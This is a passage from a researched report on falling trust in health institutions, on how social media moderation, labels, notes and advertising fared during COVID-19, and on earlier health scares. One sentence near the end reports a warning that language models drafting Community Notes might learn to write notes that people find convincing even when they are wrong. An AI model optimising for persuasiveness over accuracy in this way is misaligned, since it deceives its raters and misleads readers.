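Britain is the more useful comparison, because Britons trust one another about as little as Americans do and speak the same language. Trust in the British government also fell in 2020, after the prime minister's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, travelled across England during the lockdown. But the leaders of both main parties urged people to get vaccinated, and Britain never developed a party divide over vaccines like America's. Canada has the same social media platforms and plenty of American television, but Merkley and colleagues found less polarization over COVID-19 there among both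 politicians and the public, as Hamilton and Safford note.

These comparisons suggest that heavy social media use is not enough to produce what happened among American Republicans, and that the behaviour of party leaders matters a lot. We can't conclude much more from three or four countries. Britain and Denmark have public health services that invited people to vaccination appointments, which raises vaccination rates whatever people think of the government. Danes also read many posts in Danish, so they may have seen less of the American material than Britons did, even if they spent as much time on Facebook. Platforms might do serious harm where leaders are already fighting over a disease, but very little where leaders agree.

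### Whether trust changes outcomes

Falling trust matters for a risk institution only if it changes what people do. The most cited evidence that it does is *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022), which compared infections in 177 countries up to September 2021. Countries with more trust in government, and more trust between people, had fewer infections after the researchers adjusted for some other differences. Among middle-income and rich countries, those with more trust also had higher vaccination coverage. Pandemic preparedness scores, on which the United States had ranked first in 2019, did not predict infections.

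The researchers then calculated what would have happened if every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust and the association were causal.

| Kind of trust raised to Denmark's level | Fewer infections worldwide | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 12.9% | 5.7–17.8% |
| Trust in other people | 40.3% | 24.3–51.4% |

It is a big assumption that the association between trust and fewer infections is causal. A country with honest officials and good public services is likely to earn its people's trust, and also to run better testing and pay people to stay at home when they are ill. Trust would then be associated with fewer infections even if it did nothing to prevent them. Bollyky and colleagues found that less corrupt countries also had fewer infections, as we would expect if this explanation were right. Employers also affect infections, because someone without sick pay may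 go to work with a cough however much they trust the government.

The larger of the two estimates is also about trust between people, which a health agency can do little to change in an emergency, and the smaller is about trust in governments as a whole. Neither measures trust in an agency such as the CDC, so we can't use them to estimate how many infections resulted from the fall in trust in KFF's polls.

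Evidence about individuals has a similar weakness. In July 2020, people in New Hampshire who distrusted science agencies were also less likely to wear masks. Distrust may have put them off masks, or they may have disliked masks first and then come to distrust the agency that recommended them. In the experiments by Baxter-King and colleagues, the CDC's name still moved Republicans slightly towards its advice in 2021. This suggests that people who tell a pollster they distrust an agency may still listen to it. Trust probably affects behaviour, but the evidence is too weak to say how many people died because trust fell.

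### Childhood vaccination and measles

According to the CDC, 95.2% of American kindergartners had received both doses of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in the 2019–20 school year. By 2024–25 the figure had fallen to 92.5%, which left about 286,000 kindergartners without proof of full vaccination. The share with an exemption from at least one required vaccine rose from 2.5% to 3.6% over the same period. Measles is so contagious that about 95% of a community needs to be immune to prevent outbreaks, and some schools have much lower coverage than the national average.

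The CDC recorded more than 2,200 measles cases in 2025, the most in over thirty years, compared with 285 in 2024. Three people died. Major outbreaks occurred in West Texas and South Carolina. The country had more than 1,000 cases in the first three months of 2026.

The decline in coverage does not follow either trust series closely. Nearly all of it had happened by 2023–24, before the new federal leadership arrived, so the changes of 2025 and 2026 can't have caused it, although they may affect later classes. Most children who started kindergarten in 2024 were due their first dose between late 2019 and late 2020, and the pandemic disrupted routine appointments for much of that time. Some schools also became less strict about paperwork, and some states made exemptions easier to get than others did.

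The share of adults who called routine childhood vaccines "very safe" rose from 54% in 2019 to 70% in 2022, then fell to 57% in 2026, according to Harvard and de Beaumont. Confidence therefore peaked after false claims about COVID-19 vaccines had circulated for two years and many Republicans had stopped trusting the CDC. Support for school vaccination requirements stayed between 74% and 79% from 2021 to 2026.

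An average can hide a small group of parents moving the other way, and a few more unvaccinated children in each class are enough to let measles spread. Exposure to vaccine-sceptical content could have influenced some of those parents, as could anger at school closures, a missed check-up or an easier exemption form. The national figures cannot separate these causes.

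## Attempts to correct the record, and how well they worked

While trust was falling, platforms tried to limit the harm from false and misleading content by removing posts, ranking them lower or attaching warnings. Health organisations bought advertisements, and psychologists taught people to recognise manipulation before they encountered it. The evidence on advertising is strongest, because researchers could randomise it and then check what people did.

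### Removing posts and accounts

In December 2020 Facebook began removing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and in February 2021 it extended the rule to all vaccines. Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, followed 206 public anti-vaccine pages and groups and 110 pro-vaccine ones until February 2022. By then, Facebook had removed 65 of the anti-vaccine ones and 15 of the pro-vaccine ones.

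The researchers projected the trends of the previous year forward and compared them with what happened. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Change from the earlier trend | Anti-vaccine pages | Anti-vaccine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | −51% (−55% to −47%) | −68% (−73% to −62%) |
| Likes, comments, shares and other reactions | −27% (−72% to +90%) | +33% (+5% to +69%) |

After the removals there were far fewer posts, but each remaining post in the groups drew about four times as much engagement as the trend predicted. Broniatowski and colleagues conclude that the removals moved demand to the remaining pages and groups without reducing it. The remaining pages also had a larger proportion of posts alleging severe reactions to the vaccines.

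This is good evidence that the removals did not push engagement in groups below its earlier trend, but weaker evidence that they achieved nothing. The estimate for pages is so imprecise that engagement could have fallen by more than half. The trend also came from a year without a vaccine, and engagement might have risen further in 2021 if Facebook had left everything up. Compared with pro-vaccine groups, of which there were only eight, the 33% rise shrinks to 22% and could be due to chance.

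Facebook's structure helps explain why removal had a limited effect. Pages link to one another and can run groups, so followers of a deleted page can often find a similar one. Users also post the same link in several places within seconds, so copies survive when moderators delete one. Facebook's removals split the network of groups and pages that shared links this way, but new groups reconnected it. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, where Facebook could not remove anything, became about three times as common.

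The researchers also suggest that users got around a change Facebook made in September 2020, when its ranking formula stopped giving weight to "angry" reactions. Anti-vaccine posts then drew fewer of these reactions and more of other kinds. But the change could have produced the same pattern without anyone adapting, because people would have been shown fewer infuriating posts.

Twitter's removals had similarly disappointing results. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 400 million tweets in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020 and introduced a "five strikes" rule for repeat offenders in March 2021. The share of vaccine tweets from the most prominent American sceptics then fell, but the share from all sceptical communities rose from about 25% before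 the policies to about 60% by the end of 2022.

The researchers do not claim that Twitter's rules caused the rise. Supporters of vaccination may have stopped tweeting about vaccines once they were vaccinated, which would raise the sceptics' share even if sceptics tweeted no more than before. This explanation would less easily account for sceptical tweets also drawing more retweets per follower.

Removal could do little about the stories that Allen and her colleagues found most damaging, because flagged links drew only a tiny share of views. But that share may have been small partly because Facebook was already removing flagged posts or ranking them lower, so it doesn't prove that moderation was useless.

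### Warning labels

When a fact-checker rated a post false, Facebook usually put a warning on it and ranked it lower. In April 2020 it labelled about 50 million posts about COVID-19, using software to match them to roughly 7,500 fact-checking articles. Facebook said that 95% of the time, people who saw a warning did not go on to view the content. This figure means little without a comparison, since most people don't open unlabelled links either.

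In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) combined the results of 21 experiments involving 14,133 Americans. Warning labels lowered belief in false headlines by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 13% and 17%.

Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines had warning labels, people rated the unlabelled false ones as slightly more accurate. Readers might likewise have taken the lack of a label on the Chicago Tribune's headline as a sign that someone had checked it.

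Van der Linden and colleagues report in a review for the American Psychological Association that fact-checks reduce false beliefs but don't eliminate them, and that the effect fades as people forget the correction. People inclined to believe a claim also tend to avoid articles that refute it.

### Notes written by users

Twitter began testing a different approach in January 2021. In what is now called Community Notes, volunteers write short corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, its software fits this equation to all the ratings:

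*rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

X displays notes whose helpfulness score passes a threshold. The software gives a note a high score if 70% of left-leaning raters and 70% of right-leaning raters like it. If 90% of left-leaning raters like a note but 10% of right-leaning ones do, the software attributes most of that support to viewpoint.

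The notes that X displays are usually accurate. Matthew Allen, John Ayers and colleagues (2024) checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccination from the first year after the program's worldwide launch and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) examined 1.7 million notes and found that X had displayed fewer than one in ten. Requiring agreement keeps out partisan notes, but it can also keep out accurate notes on subjects that divide the parties, such as vaccines.

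Notes also arrive late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) estimated that a note cut later reposts by about 46%, but total reposts over the post's life by only about 12%. This implies that around three-quarters of the reposting had happened before the note appeared.

### Doctors' videos and the 2020 holidays

Health organisations could also use the platforms to spread their own messages. *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* (Breza, Stanford and colleagues, 2021) tested this during the winter wave of 2020. Doctors and nurses recorded 20-second videos urging people to stay at home for Thanksgiving and Christmas. The researchers ran the videos as Facebook advertisements in randomly chosen postal areas across 820 counties in 13 states. They reached about 12 million users before Thanksgiving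 and 23 million before Christmas.

The researchers targeted three-quarters of the postal areas in some counties and a quarter in others. Measured against February 2020 levels, the distance people travelled in the three days before each holiday was 0.99 percentage points lower in the heavily targeted counties (95% interval 0.37 to 1.62). Targeted postal areas recorded 3.5% fewer infections than the others in the two weeks starting five days after the holiday (0.7% to 6.2%). The videos did not change how many people left home on the holiday itself.

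A 3.5% drop in infections is surprisingly large for a campaign in which only about one viewing in eight lasted at least three seconds, and the true effect may be nearer the low end of the estimated range. But the trial was randomised, and infections had not differed between the areas beforehand. The effect was similar in Republican and Democratic counties, although the researchers had dropped 60 rural, strongly pro-Trump counties before Christmas because they feared a backlash.

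### Advertising for vaccination

Many of the same researchers then tested whether doctors' videos could increase vaccination. *The impact of large-scale social media advertising campaigns on COVID-19 vaccination*, by Ho, Breza and colleagues, describes campaigns that reached 17.8 million Facebook users in the United States and 11.5 million in France during the winter of 2021–22. Some videos answered common questions about the vaccines, while others asked viewers to encourage their friends. None had a detectable effect on vaccination. For the videos that answered questions, the American results rule out a gain of more than about 0.13 percentage points in a county's vaccination rate.

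People watched these videos more than the holiday ones, so lack of attention probably wasn't the problem. Ho and colleagues suggest that by then most people who were still unvaccinated had made up their minds. Omicron may also have made vaccination look less worthwhile, because it infected many vaccinated people.

*Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) gives a more hopeful picture of the vaccines' first year. It combined 819 randomised tests of advertisements that 174 health organisations ran on Facebook and Instagram for $39.4 million. The advertisements raised the share of favourable survey answers by 0.55 percentage points, from 55.7%. The reported significance level implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 points. Across 2.1 billion people, that is about 11.6 million influenced, at $3.41 each.

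The researchers then estimated a cost of $5.68 per added vaccination. They compared survey answers with vaccination rates across US counties, which suggested that a one-point rise in favourable answers would raise vaccination by 0.6 points. The $5.68 is much less certain than the $3.41, because counties with favourable attitudes also differ in other ways, such as how easy it is to get an appointment. In addition, the advertisements worked best at telling people how to get a vaccine (1.23 points) and had no significant average effect on willingness to have one.

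The two studies may conflict. The estimate by Athey and colleagues implies a gain of about 0.33 points in vaccination among people reached. If more than about 40% of the residents in Ho's targeted counties saw the videos, a gain that large among viewers would have raised county-wide vaccination by more than the limit of 0.13 points. The difference in timing could explain any conflict, because advertisements in early 2021 reached many people who had not yet decided or did not know where to get vaccinated.

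Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, tried a messenger whom reluctant Republicans might trust more than a doctor. In October 2021 they spent about $100,000 showing YouTube users a 27-second video of Donald Trump recommending the vaccine in Fox News interviews. They randomly assigned which counties with low vaccination rates got the advertisement. They estimated that it led to 103 extra vaccinations in the average targeted county, or about 104,000 across 1,014 counties.

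The advertisement cost an estimated $1 or so per vaccination, but the one-sided p-value was 0.097, which is weaker than the usual standard of evidence. That p-value corresponds roughly to a 95% interval from 50 fewer vaccinations per county to 260 more, so the advertisement may have had no effect. The choice of counties was sensible, since Baxter-King and colleagues had found that Trump's endorsement put Democrats off.

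Athey and colleagues also collected the costs of other ways to raise vaccination.

| Method | Cost per added vaccination | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trump video on YouTube | about $1 | Randomised counties, vaccination records; possibly no effect |
| Health advertisements on Facebook and Instagram | $5.68 | Randomised survey results, converted to vaccinations |
| Ohio's vaccine lottery | $49–68 | Observational estimates, disputed |
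| Cash payments | about $400 | Randomised trial |
| Doctors' videos, winter 2021–22 | no gain detected | Randomised areas, vaccination records |

Based on the earlier estimate of an unvaccinated American's risk, roughly 270 to 460 lasting vaccinations from early 2021 would have prevented one death. Even at $400 per vaccination, that is less than $200,000 per death prevented, far below the $10 million or more that US agencies commonly use as the value of saving a life. Advertising would therefore have been worthwhile even at many times the estimated cost, if it worked at all.

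The platforms that spread the Tribune's headline could also carry a doctor's message to 23 million people within two weeks. The trials suggest that such messages can help when people face an immediate choice and haven't made up their minds. But the effect is small and depends on continued spending. The difference in infections soon disappeared after the holiday campaigns.

### Teaching people to recognise manipulation

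Psychological inoculation, or "prebunking", tries to prepare people for false claims before they meet them. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* (van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Compton, 2020) describes how it is modelled on vaccination. Warning people that somebody may try to mislead them puts them on guard, and showing them a weakened example with a rebuttal gives them practice in resisting. In the online game *Bad News*, players play a producer of fake news and learn six common techniques. *Go Viral!*, made with the British government and the WHO, covers fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories about COVID-19.

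Teaching people to recognise misleading techniques has an advantage over labelling individual claims, because it can also help with claims that nobody has labelled. Someone who has learned to ask whether one event caused another might not be misled by the Tribune's unflagged headline.

Researchers who worked on these games suggested that society could reach "herd immunity" to misinformation if enough people learned to resist it. That seems optimistic, because playing is voluntary, and the people most likely to spread false claims may never play. According to the review by van der Linden and colleagues, the benefits last at least a week, and three months or more with reminders. A field study on YouTube found that short videos helped people recognise manipulation, but no field study had tested whether people then shared less misinformation. Some lessons also made people slightly more suspicious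 of ambiguous but real news.

A simpler approach is to remind people to think about accuracy. In one field study on Twitter, a single reminder improved the quality of the news sources people shared over the next 24 hours. Other experiments have found small effects or none, including no effect in a sample of American conservatives.

### Did moderation itself damage trust?

Critics say that removing posts did more harm than leaving them up, and their best example is Facebook's policy on the origin of the virus. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the virus was "man-made or manufactured". It stopped in May, when President Biden ordered a new intelligence review of the origin. Some US intelligence agencies now favour a laboratory accident, mostly with low confidence, and others favour natural spread from animals.

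Facebook's rule was narrower than critics often suggest, because it did not cover the claim that an unaltered virus had escaped from a laboratory. But users could easily miss that distinction, and removing posts implied that the matter was settled. If agencies lose more trust from confident mistakes than from tentative ones, the same probably applies to a platform that deletes a claim and later allows it.

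Contacts between officials and platforms made this worse. In 2021 White House staff repeatedly pressed Facebook to do more about posts that discouraged vaccination. In internal messages that Congress later obtained, a Facebook employee said that the company had removed claims that the virus was man-made because of pressure from the administration and others, and that it should not have. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, Meta, wrote in 2024 that the pressure had been wrong but that the decisions were Meta's own.

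Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued, arguing that officials had coerced platforms into censorship. Two of the five had written the Great Barrington Declaration. The Supreme Court ruled against them six to three in *Murthy v. Missouri* in June 2024. It held that they lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, because they had not shown that government pressure caused the restrictions on their posts or was likely to cause more. The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the right to free speech. The three dissenting justices thought that at least one user had standing and that the pressure was probably unconstitutional.

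Defenders of moderation reply that platforms had their own reasons to act and had begun removing posts before many of the contacts. Most of the fall in trust among Republicans between 2020 and 2023 also came before Facebook made its rules on vaccines and man-made viruses, which supports the defenders' case. Moderation could still have contributed to the later fall, or kept trust from recovering. On Twitter, sceptical communities talked more about civil liberties and politics after enforcement began, which Broniatowski and colleagues tentatively interpret as a backlash.

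Researchers have not measured how much moderation reduced trust. The risk of losing trust was probably greatest when platforms limited true stories with misleading implications. Facebook told the White House in 2021 that it was limiting the spread of some "often-true" content that could discourage vaccination. Limiting such stories might have prevented more vaccine refusals than deleting falsehoods, but it is much harder to defend to someone who learns that a platform hid accurate news.

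### From fact-checkers to notes drafted by AI

Platforms have since retreated from these policies. Twitter stopped enforcing its COVID-19 misinformation rules in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought it. In January 2025 Zuckerberg said fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. That April, Meta stopped using fact-checkers in the United States and began showing notes written by users instead. Unlike a fact-checker's rating, a note does not make Meta rank the post lower. TikTok added its own version, called Footnotes, but kept its fact-checkers.

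In July 2025 X began letting AI systems propose notes, while people continued to rate them. *Supernotes* (De and colleagues, 2025) had used a language model to combine several users' notes on a post into one. Participants preferred the combined note to the best existing note 75% of the time. This shows that a model can write an acceptable summary, but it is weaker evidence that a model can investigate a new medical claim correctly.

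AI could also make notes appear sooner. A note that prevents 46% of later reposts would prevent 23% of all reposts if it appeared when half were still to come, about twice the present figure. A model can draft a note within minutes, but the note still can't appear until enough raters with different views have rated it. Li and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at X, warn that a flood of AI drafts could overwhelm the raters, and that models might learn to write notes that people find convincing even when the notes are wrong.

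## Health scares and crisis rumours before social media

Moderation could at best have undone whatever harm the platforms added, so we need to know how people reacted to frightening health claims before platforms existed. Several earlier scares are documented well enough to compare. In the worst of them, vaccination fell by much more than anyone has attributed to social media during COVID-19.

### Masks in San Francisco

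In October 1918, during the influenza pandemic, San Francisco ordered everyone to wear a mask in public. Officials and newspapers described widespread compliance at first, according to PolitiFact, though police arrested nearly 300 people for refusing a mask or wearing it badly, according to Lansing City Pulse. The city dropped the order in November. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Mask Slackers of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, the city restored the order at a meeting on 17 January 1919 as cases rose, and a resident there announced that she had founded an Anti-Mask League.

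About a week later the League drew 4,500 people to a public meeting. *Masking Trouble*, from the international vaccine alliance Gavi, describes businessmen who had lost money, people who resented the health officer's power and people who doubted that masks worked. The city ended the order in February. Nobody measured how many people stopped wearing masks or died as a result. Few other places had organised resistance.

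### The whooping-cough vaccine in Britain

In 1974, doctors in London described 36 children who had developed acute neurological illness within 28 days of a whooping cough (pertussis) vaccination. The cases came from 11 years of admissions to one hospital. *Pertussis Vaccine, Unfairly Maligned* points out that the doctors did not claim the vaccine was the cause, and that some of the children had other probable diagnoses. But the press publicised the cases widely. Millward (2016) describes in *A Disability Act?* how parents who believed that vaccines had disabled their children campaigned for compensation, with support from some doctors.

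Coincidence would have produced many such stories. About one child in 400 has a first convulsion between the ages of three and nine months. If children get three injections in those months, roughly one in 10,000 will have a first convulsion within three days of an injection by chance. Britain then had more than 600,000 births a year, so if four-fifths of babies had received a harmless vaccine, about 50 a year would still have had a first convulsion within three days of an injection.

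The share of English children vaccinated against whooping cough by the age of two fell from 79% in 1973 to 31% in 1978, according to Amirthalingam, Gupta and Campbell's *Pertussis immunisation and control in England and Wales, 1957 to 2012* (2013). Gavi's *The 1970s whooping cough vaccine scare* reports that it was as low as 9% in some areas.

Parents had some reason for doubt. A 1969 survey had found that the vaccines in use before 1968 were only 20–30% effective, although manufacturers had since made them stronger. Researchers also needed several years to study whether the vaccine was safe, as Elizabeth Miller, who worked on the studies, recalls in *Controversies and challenges of vaccination*. The first large study, in 1981, estimated that one vaccination in 310,000 led to lasting neurological damage in a previously healthy child, but the plausible range ran from one in 54,000 to one in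 5.3 million. Later research found that a rare genetic disorder could explain such cases.

The first epidemic ran from 1977 to 1979, with 102,500 reported cases across the United Kingdom and up to 5,000 hospital admissions in England and Wales. CDC's *Pertussis -- England and Wales* gives good evidence that the fall in vaccination caused it. Between the early 1970s and 1976–81, reported cases rose 4.4-fold among children aged one to four, many of whose parents had refused the vaccine, but only 1.8-fold among children aged five to nine, some of whom had been vaccinated before the scare. A larger epidemic began in 1981.

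Estimates of deaths in the first epidemic range from 32 to 38. The government gave Parliament lower figures for England and Wales, seven in 1977 and 12 in 1978, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of debates. Even the higher estimates do not clearly exceed earlier death rates. Hansard (1974) lists 15 deaths in 1970 and 26 in 1971, when nearly four-fifths of children were vaccinated. Better hospital care had made the disease less deadly, so the scare mostly caused severe illness. It also caused some deaths, as the number would otherwise have kept falling.

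Coverage passed 75% again in 1988 and reached 92% in 1992. The epidemics persuaded some parents to vaccinate. The government also ran a publicity campaign, appointed local coordinators and paid family doctors who met vaccination targets. Recovery took about 15 years from the start of the scare, even though the evidence had come to favour the vaccine well before then.

### MMR and autism

In February 1998, *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism, based on 12 children. At a press conference, Wakefield claimed much more than the paper could support, according to *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review that compares the affair with a later autism scare. Large studies found no link. The journal retracted the paper in 2010, after investigations showed it was fraudulent.

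In England, official figures show that MMR coverage by age two fell from 91% in 1997–98 to 80% in 2003–04 and did not pass 90% again until 2011–12. *The influence of maternal mental illness on vaccination uptake in children*, which follows a large group of British children, reports a smaller fall, from 93% to 87%, partly because it averages over several years. Parents seem to have reacted to MMR more than to vaccination in general, since many who refused it still accepted other childhood vaccines (Speers and Lewis, 2004).

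The best evidence that the press contributed comes from south Wales, where the *South Wales Evening Post* campaigned against MMR for three months. *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks* reports that uptake fell significantly in the areas the newspaper served compared with the local average. This resembles a natural experiment, because families outside the circulation area got the same national news but not the local campaign. The comparison is imperfect because the editors may have chosen the subject in response to their readers' existing worries.

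Much of the harm came years later. *Measles resurgence in England* reports that outbreaks between 2000 and 2013 mainly affected children who had missed the vaccine during the scare. A 2013 campaign to vaccinate 10- to 16-year-olds helped end them. Facebook and Twitter can't have started the fall in vaccination coverage, because neither was open to the public until 2006. Coverage then rose for several years while both were growing quickly.

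### The polio boycott in northern Nigeria

In 2003, political and religious leaders in northern Nigeria said the oral polio vaccine contained substances that made women infertile. Some also claimed it contained HIV or could cause cancer. *Listening to the rumours* (Ghinai, Willott and colleagues, 2013) counts five states that boycotted the vaccine, while *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (Jegede, 2007) counts three. The boycott started in Kano and lasted about a year there. Ghinai and colleagues attribute the delay in resolving it largely to local rumours, which prominent men intensified by speaking out.

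The rumours drew on real grievances. In 1996 the drug company Pfizer tested a new antibiotic, Trovan, on children in Kano during a meningitis epidemic, and families later accused it of doing so without proper consent. In the 1980s the national government had introduced a policy of no more than four children per woman, which made a secret plan to limit births seem less far-fetched. Modern health services already had little reach in the north, where only 8% of people used them in 2003, compared with 64% in the south, according to figures from Jegede cited in *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops affect the polio*.

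WHO recorded 202 cases of wild polio in Nigeria in 2002 and 1,122 in 2006, and the virus spread from there to countries that had eliminated it. The boycott can't account for the whole increase, because vaccination in the north was weak both before and after it. Kano resumed vaccination in 2004 with doses made in Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country. Nigeria recorded its last known case of wild polio in 2016.

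### AIDS denial in the South African government

AIDS denialists claim that HIV does not cause AIDS, or that the drugs used against it do more harm than the virus. *A socio-political history of South Africa's National Health Insurance* traces how the idea reached Thabo Mbeki shortly before he became South Africa's president in 1999. Acquaintances showed him a newspaper article by a magistrate with no medical training, who had borrowed arguments from American denialists. Mbeki reportedly also read denialist websites, so the internet may have played a part. He later put several prominent denialists on an advisory panel, and his government delayed providing antiretroviral drugs, which suppress HIV and can stop mothers from passing it to their babies.

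Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard compared the number of people who received these drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number the government could reasonably have treated. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* summarises the toll of the shortfall as more than 330,000 lives lost and 35,000 babies born with HIV. The researchers estimated that untreated patients lost about 2.2 million years of life, or fewer than seven years each, because the drugs of the time postponed death but did not cure the disease. They estimated that each infected baby lost about 46 years.

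The estimate depends on what "reasonably" means. Drug prices were falling quickly in those years, and a poor rural clinic might not have been able to treat patients even with a willing president. *Conspiracy beliefs and knowledge about HIV origins among adolescents in Soweto* cites a calculation by Nicoli Nattrass, who found that starting both treatment and prevention earlier would have averted 171,000 infections. Her figure can't be used to check the 35,000, because she used a different starting date and comparison, but both calculations imply very large harm.

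Most of the people who died had not refused treatment. The government controlled the supply of medicine, so a false claim that convinced a few powerful people could do more damage than one that made millions of patients slightly more hesitant. Activists took the government to court, and a national treatment programme began in 2004. The decline in life expectancy had largely reversed as treatment expanded, according to *Antiretroviral therapy and population mortality* (Suthar and Bärnighausen, 2017).

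### The disclosure of the Tuskegee study

Institutions can also lose trust by behaving badly. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of poor Black men in and around Tuskegee, Alabama. Most of the men had syphilis, and the Service withheld treatment to see how the disease progressed. Staff told the men they were being treated for "bad blood". The Associated Press exposed the study in July 1972.

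Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, tried to measure whether the news kept other Black men away from doctors. They assumed that men who most resembled the victims, and lived closest to them, would react most strongly. Their method compares three differences at once, which in simplified form looks like this:

*effect = (change for Black men − change for white men) near Tuskegee − (change for Black men − change for white men) far away*

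Suppose that after 1972 Black men near Tuskegee made one fewer doctor's visit a year, while white men there made 0.2 more. The first bracket is then −1.2. If the same calculation gives −0.2 in distant states, the estimated effect is one fewer visit a year. Comparing Black and white men near Tuskegee removes changes that affected everyone in Alabama, and subtracting the second bracket removes changes that affected Black men nationwide.

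Among people aged 45 to 74, Black men who lived one standard deviation closer to Tuskegee made 1.29 fewer doctor visits a year relative to white men and 0.97 fewer relative to Black women. These declines equal 20–30% of Black men's average before the disclosure. Their death rate rose by about 3.5% relative to white men and 7% relative to Black women. Alsan and Wanamaker calculate that the disclosure shortened Black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.4 years, which would be about 35% of the 3.9-year gap between Black and white men in 1980.

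Critics doubted that the disclosure had caused all this. Aaron Carroll, in The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* (2016), found it hard to believe that Black men would lose trust without sharing their fears with Black women, who showed no such effect. He also noted that a circle around Tuskegee takes in most of the Deep South, where doctors and hospitals might have turned Black men away for other reasons. Bill Gardner added, in The Incidental Economist's *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men’s health*, that the survey behind the study measured trust in doctors only in 1998, so it shows more mistrust near Tuskegee but not that mistrust rose after 1972.

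Alsan and Wanamaker anticipated some of these points. They suggest that women had more contact with doctors, for instance through childbirth, and so had more experience to weigh against the news. Their results also held within the South alone. When they repeated the analysis with other places substituted for Tuskegee, the real estimates were larger than 92% to 98% of the substitute estimates. That makes coincidence less likely, but up to 8% of the substitutes, which had no connection to the study, produced an effect at least as large.

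The economist Robert Kaestner went further in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (2024). He reanalysed the mortality data, found no credible evidence of an increase in deaths, and attributed the earlier finding to unsupported assumptions and faulty methods. The disclosure may well have made some men avoid doctors, but the figure of 1.4 years is too contested to use as a measure of the harm done by lost trust.

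### Pakistan after the CIA's sham vaccination campaign

Pakistanis learned of the CIA's sham vaccination drive in July 2011. The Taliban had campaigned against vaccines since the early 2000s, and now they had a true story to use. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, estimated how childhood vaccination changed afterwards.

They expected the Taliban's message to persuade more parents in districts with more support for Islamist parties. So they compared children born before and after the disclosure, in districts with high and low support. This is a comparison of two differences:

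*effect = (later children − earlier children) in high-support districts − (later children − earlier children) in low-support districts*

Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts near the top of the range of support, compared with those near the bottom. These are relative falls, so if 60% of children would otherwise have had a vaccine, a 23% fall would leave about 46%. The decline was larger among girls than boys, according to Medical Xpress (2021).

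Like the Brazilian study of distancing, this one assumes the two groups of places would otherwise have followed similar trends. This may not hold, because militants also threatened and killed vaccinators in some areas, so some parents may have lost access to vaccines rather than confidence in them. The estimate also leaves out any loss of trust that all districts shared.

It can't separate the effect of the CIA's conduct from that of the propaganda about it either. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann write in their summary for the Cato Institute that the real involvement of Pakistani doctors in espionage made the Taliban's arguments more credible, so the two causes probably depended on each other. This is the best evidence for the earlier suggestion that exposing a government's secret vaccine campaign can do more harm than the campaign itself. Social media existed by 2011, but the Taliban did not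 need it to reach parents in the districts where they had the most support.

### The earlier cases beside COVID-19

| Case | Main channels | Change in behaviour | Harm | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks, San Francisco, 1918–19 | Public meetings, press | Not measured | Not measured | City ended the order within weeks |
| Whooping-cough vaccine, Britain, 1970s | Press, parents' campaign, some doctors | Coverage fell from 79% to 31% | 102,500 cases and 32–38 deaths in the first epidemic | About 15 years |
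| MMR, England, from 1998 | Medical journal, press | Coverage fell from 91% to 80% | Measles outbreaks until 2013 | About 14 years |
| Polio vaccine, northern Nigeria, 2003 | Local rumours, prominent leaders | Three to five states boycotted the vaccine | Cases rose from 202 to 1,122 a year by 2006, partly for other reasons | Kano resumed after a year |
| AIDS denial, South Africa, 2000–05 | Articles, activists, the president | Government delayed treatment | Over 330,000 lives lost, 35,000 infants infected | National treatment began in 2004 |
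| Tuskegee disclosure, 1972 | Press | 20–30% fewer doctor's visits among the men most affected | Up to 1.4 years of life, disputed | Unknown |
| Sham campaign, Pakistan, 2011 | Press, Taliban propaganda | Vaccination fell 23–39% in the districts most affected | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| COVID-19 vaccines, United States, 2021–22 | Social media, television, politicians | 19% had no dose by the end of 2022; Facebook links may have cost up to 3 million vaccinations | Roughly 6,500–11,300 deaths from those lost vaccinations | No earlier coverage to regain |

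Compliance fell sharply in some cases without social media. The British fall of 48 percentage points is more than twice the share of Americans who, for whatever reason, never had a COVID-19 vaccine. The Facebook estimate is less than 1% of the US population, but it covers only one channel, whereas the British figure includes every cause.

The cases also differ in the vaccine and the disease. British parents turned down a familiar vaccine for a disease that had become uncommon. Americans had less reason to trust their vaccine because it was new, but more reason to want it because the pandemic was killing thousands of people a week.

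We can't infer from these cases that scares were usually worse before social media. Historians and economists study famous scares, which became famous because they were severe. If 50 newspaper stories about vaccines had frightened some parents in the 1970s and 49 had been forgotten within a month, the record would consist almost entirely of the one that lasted.

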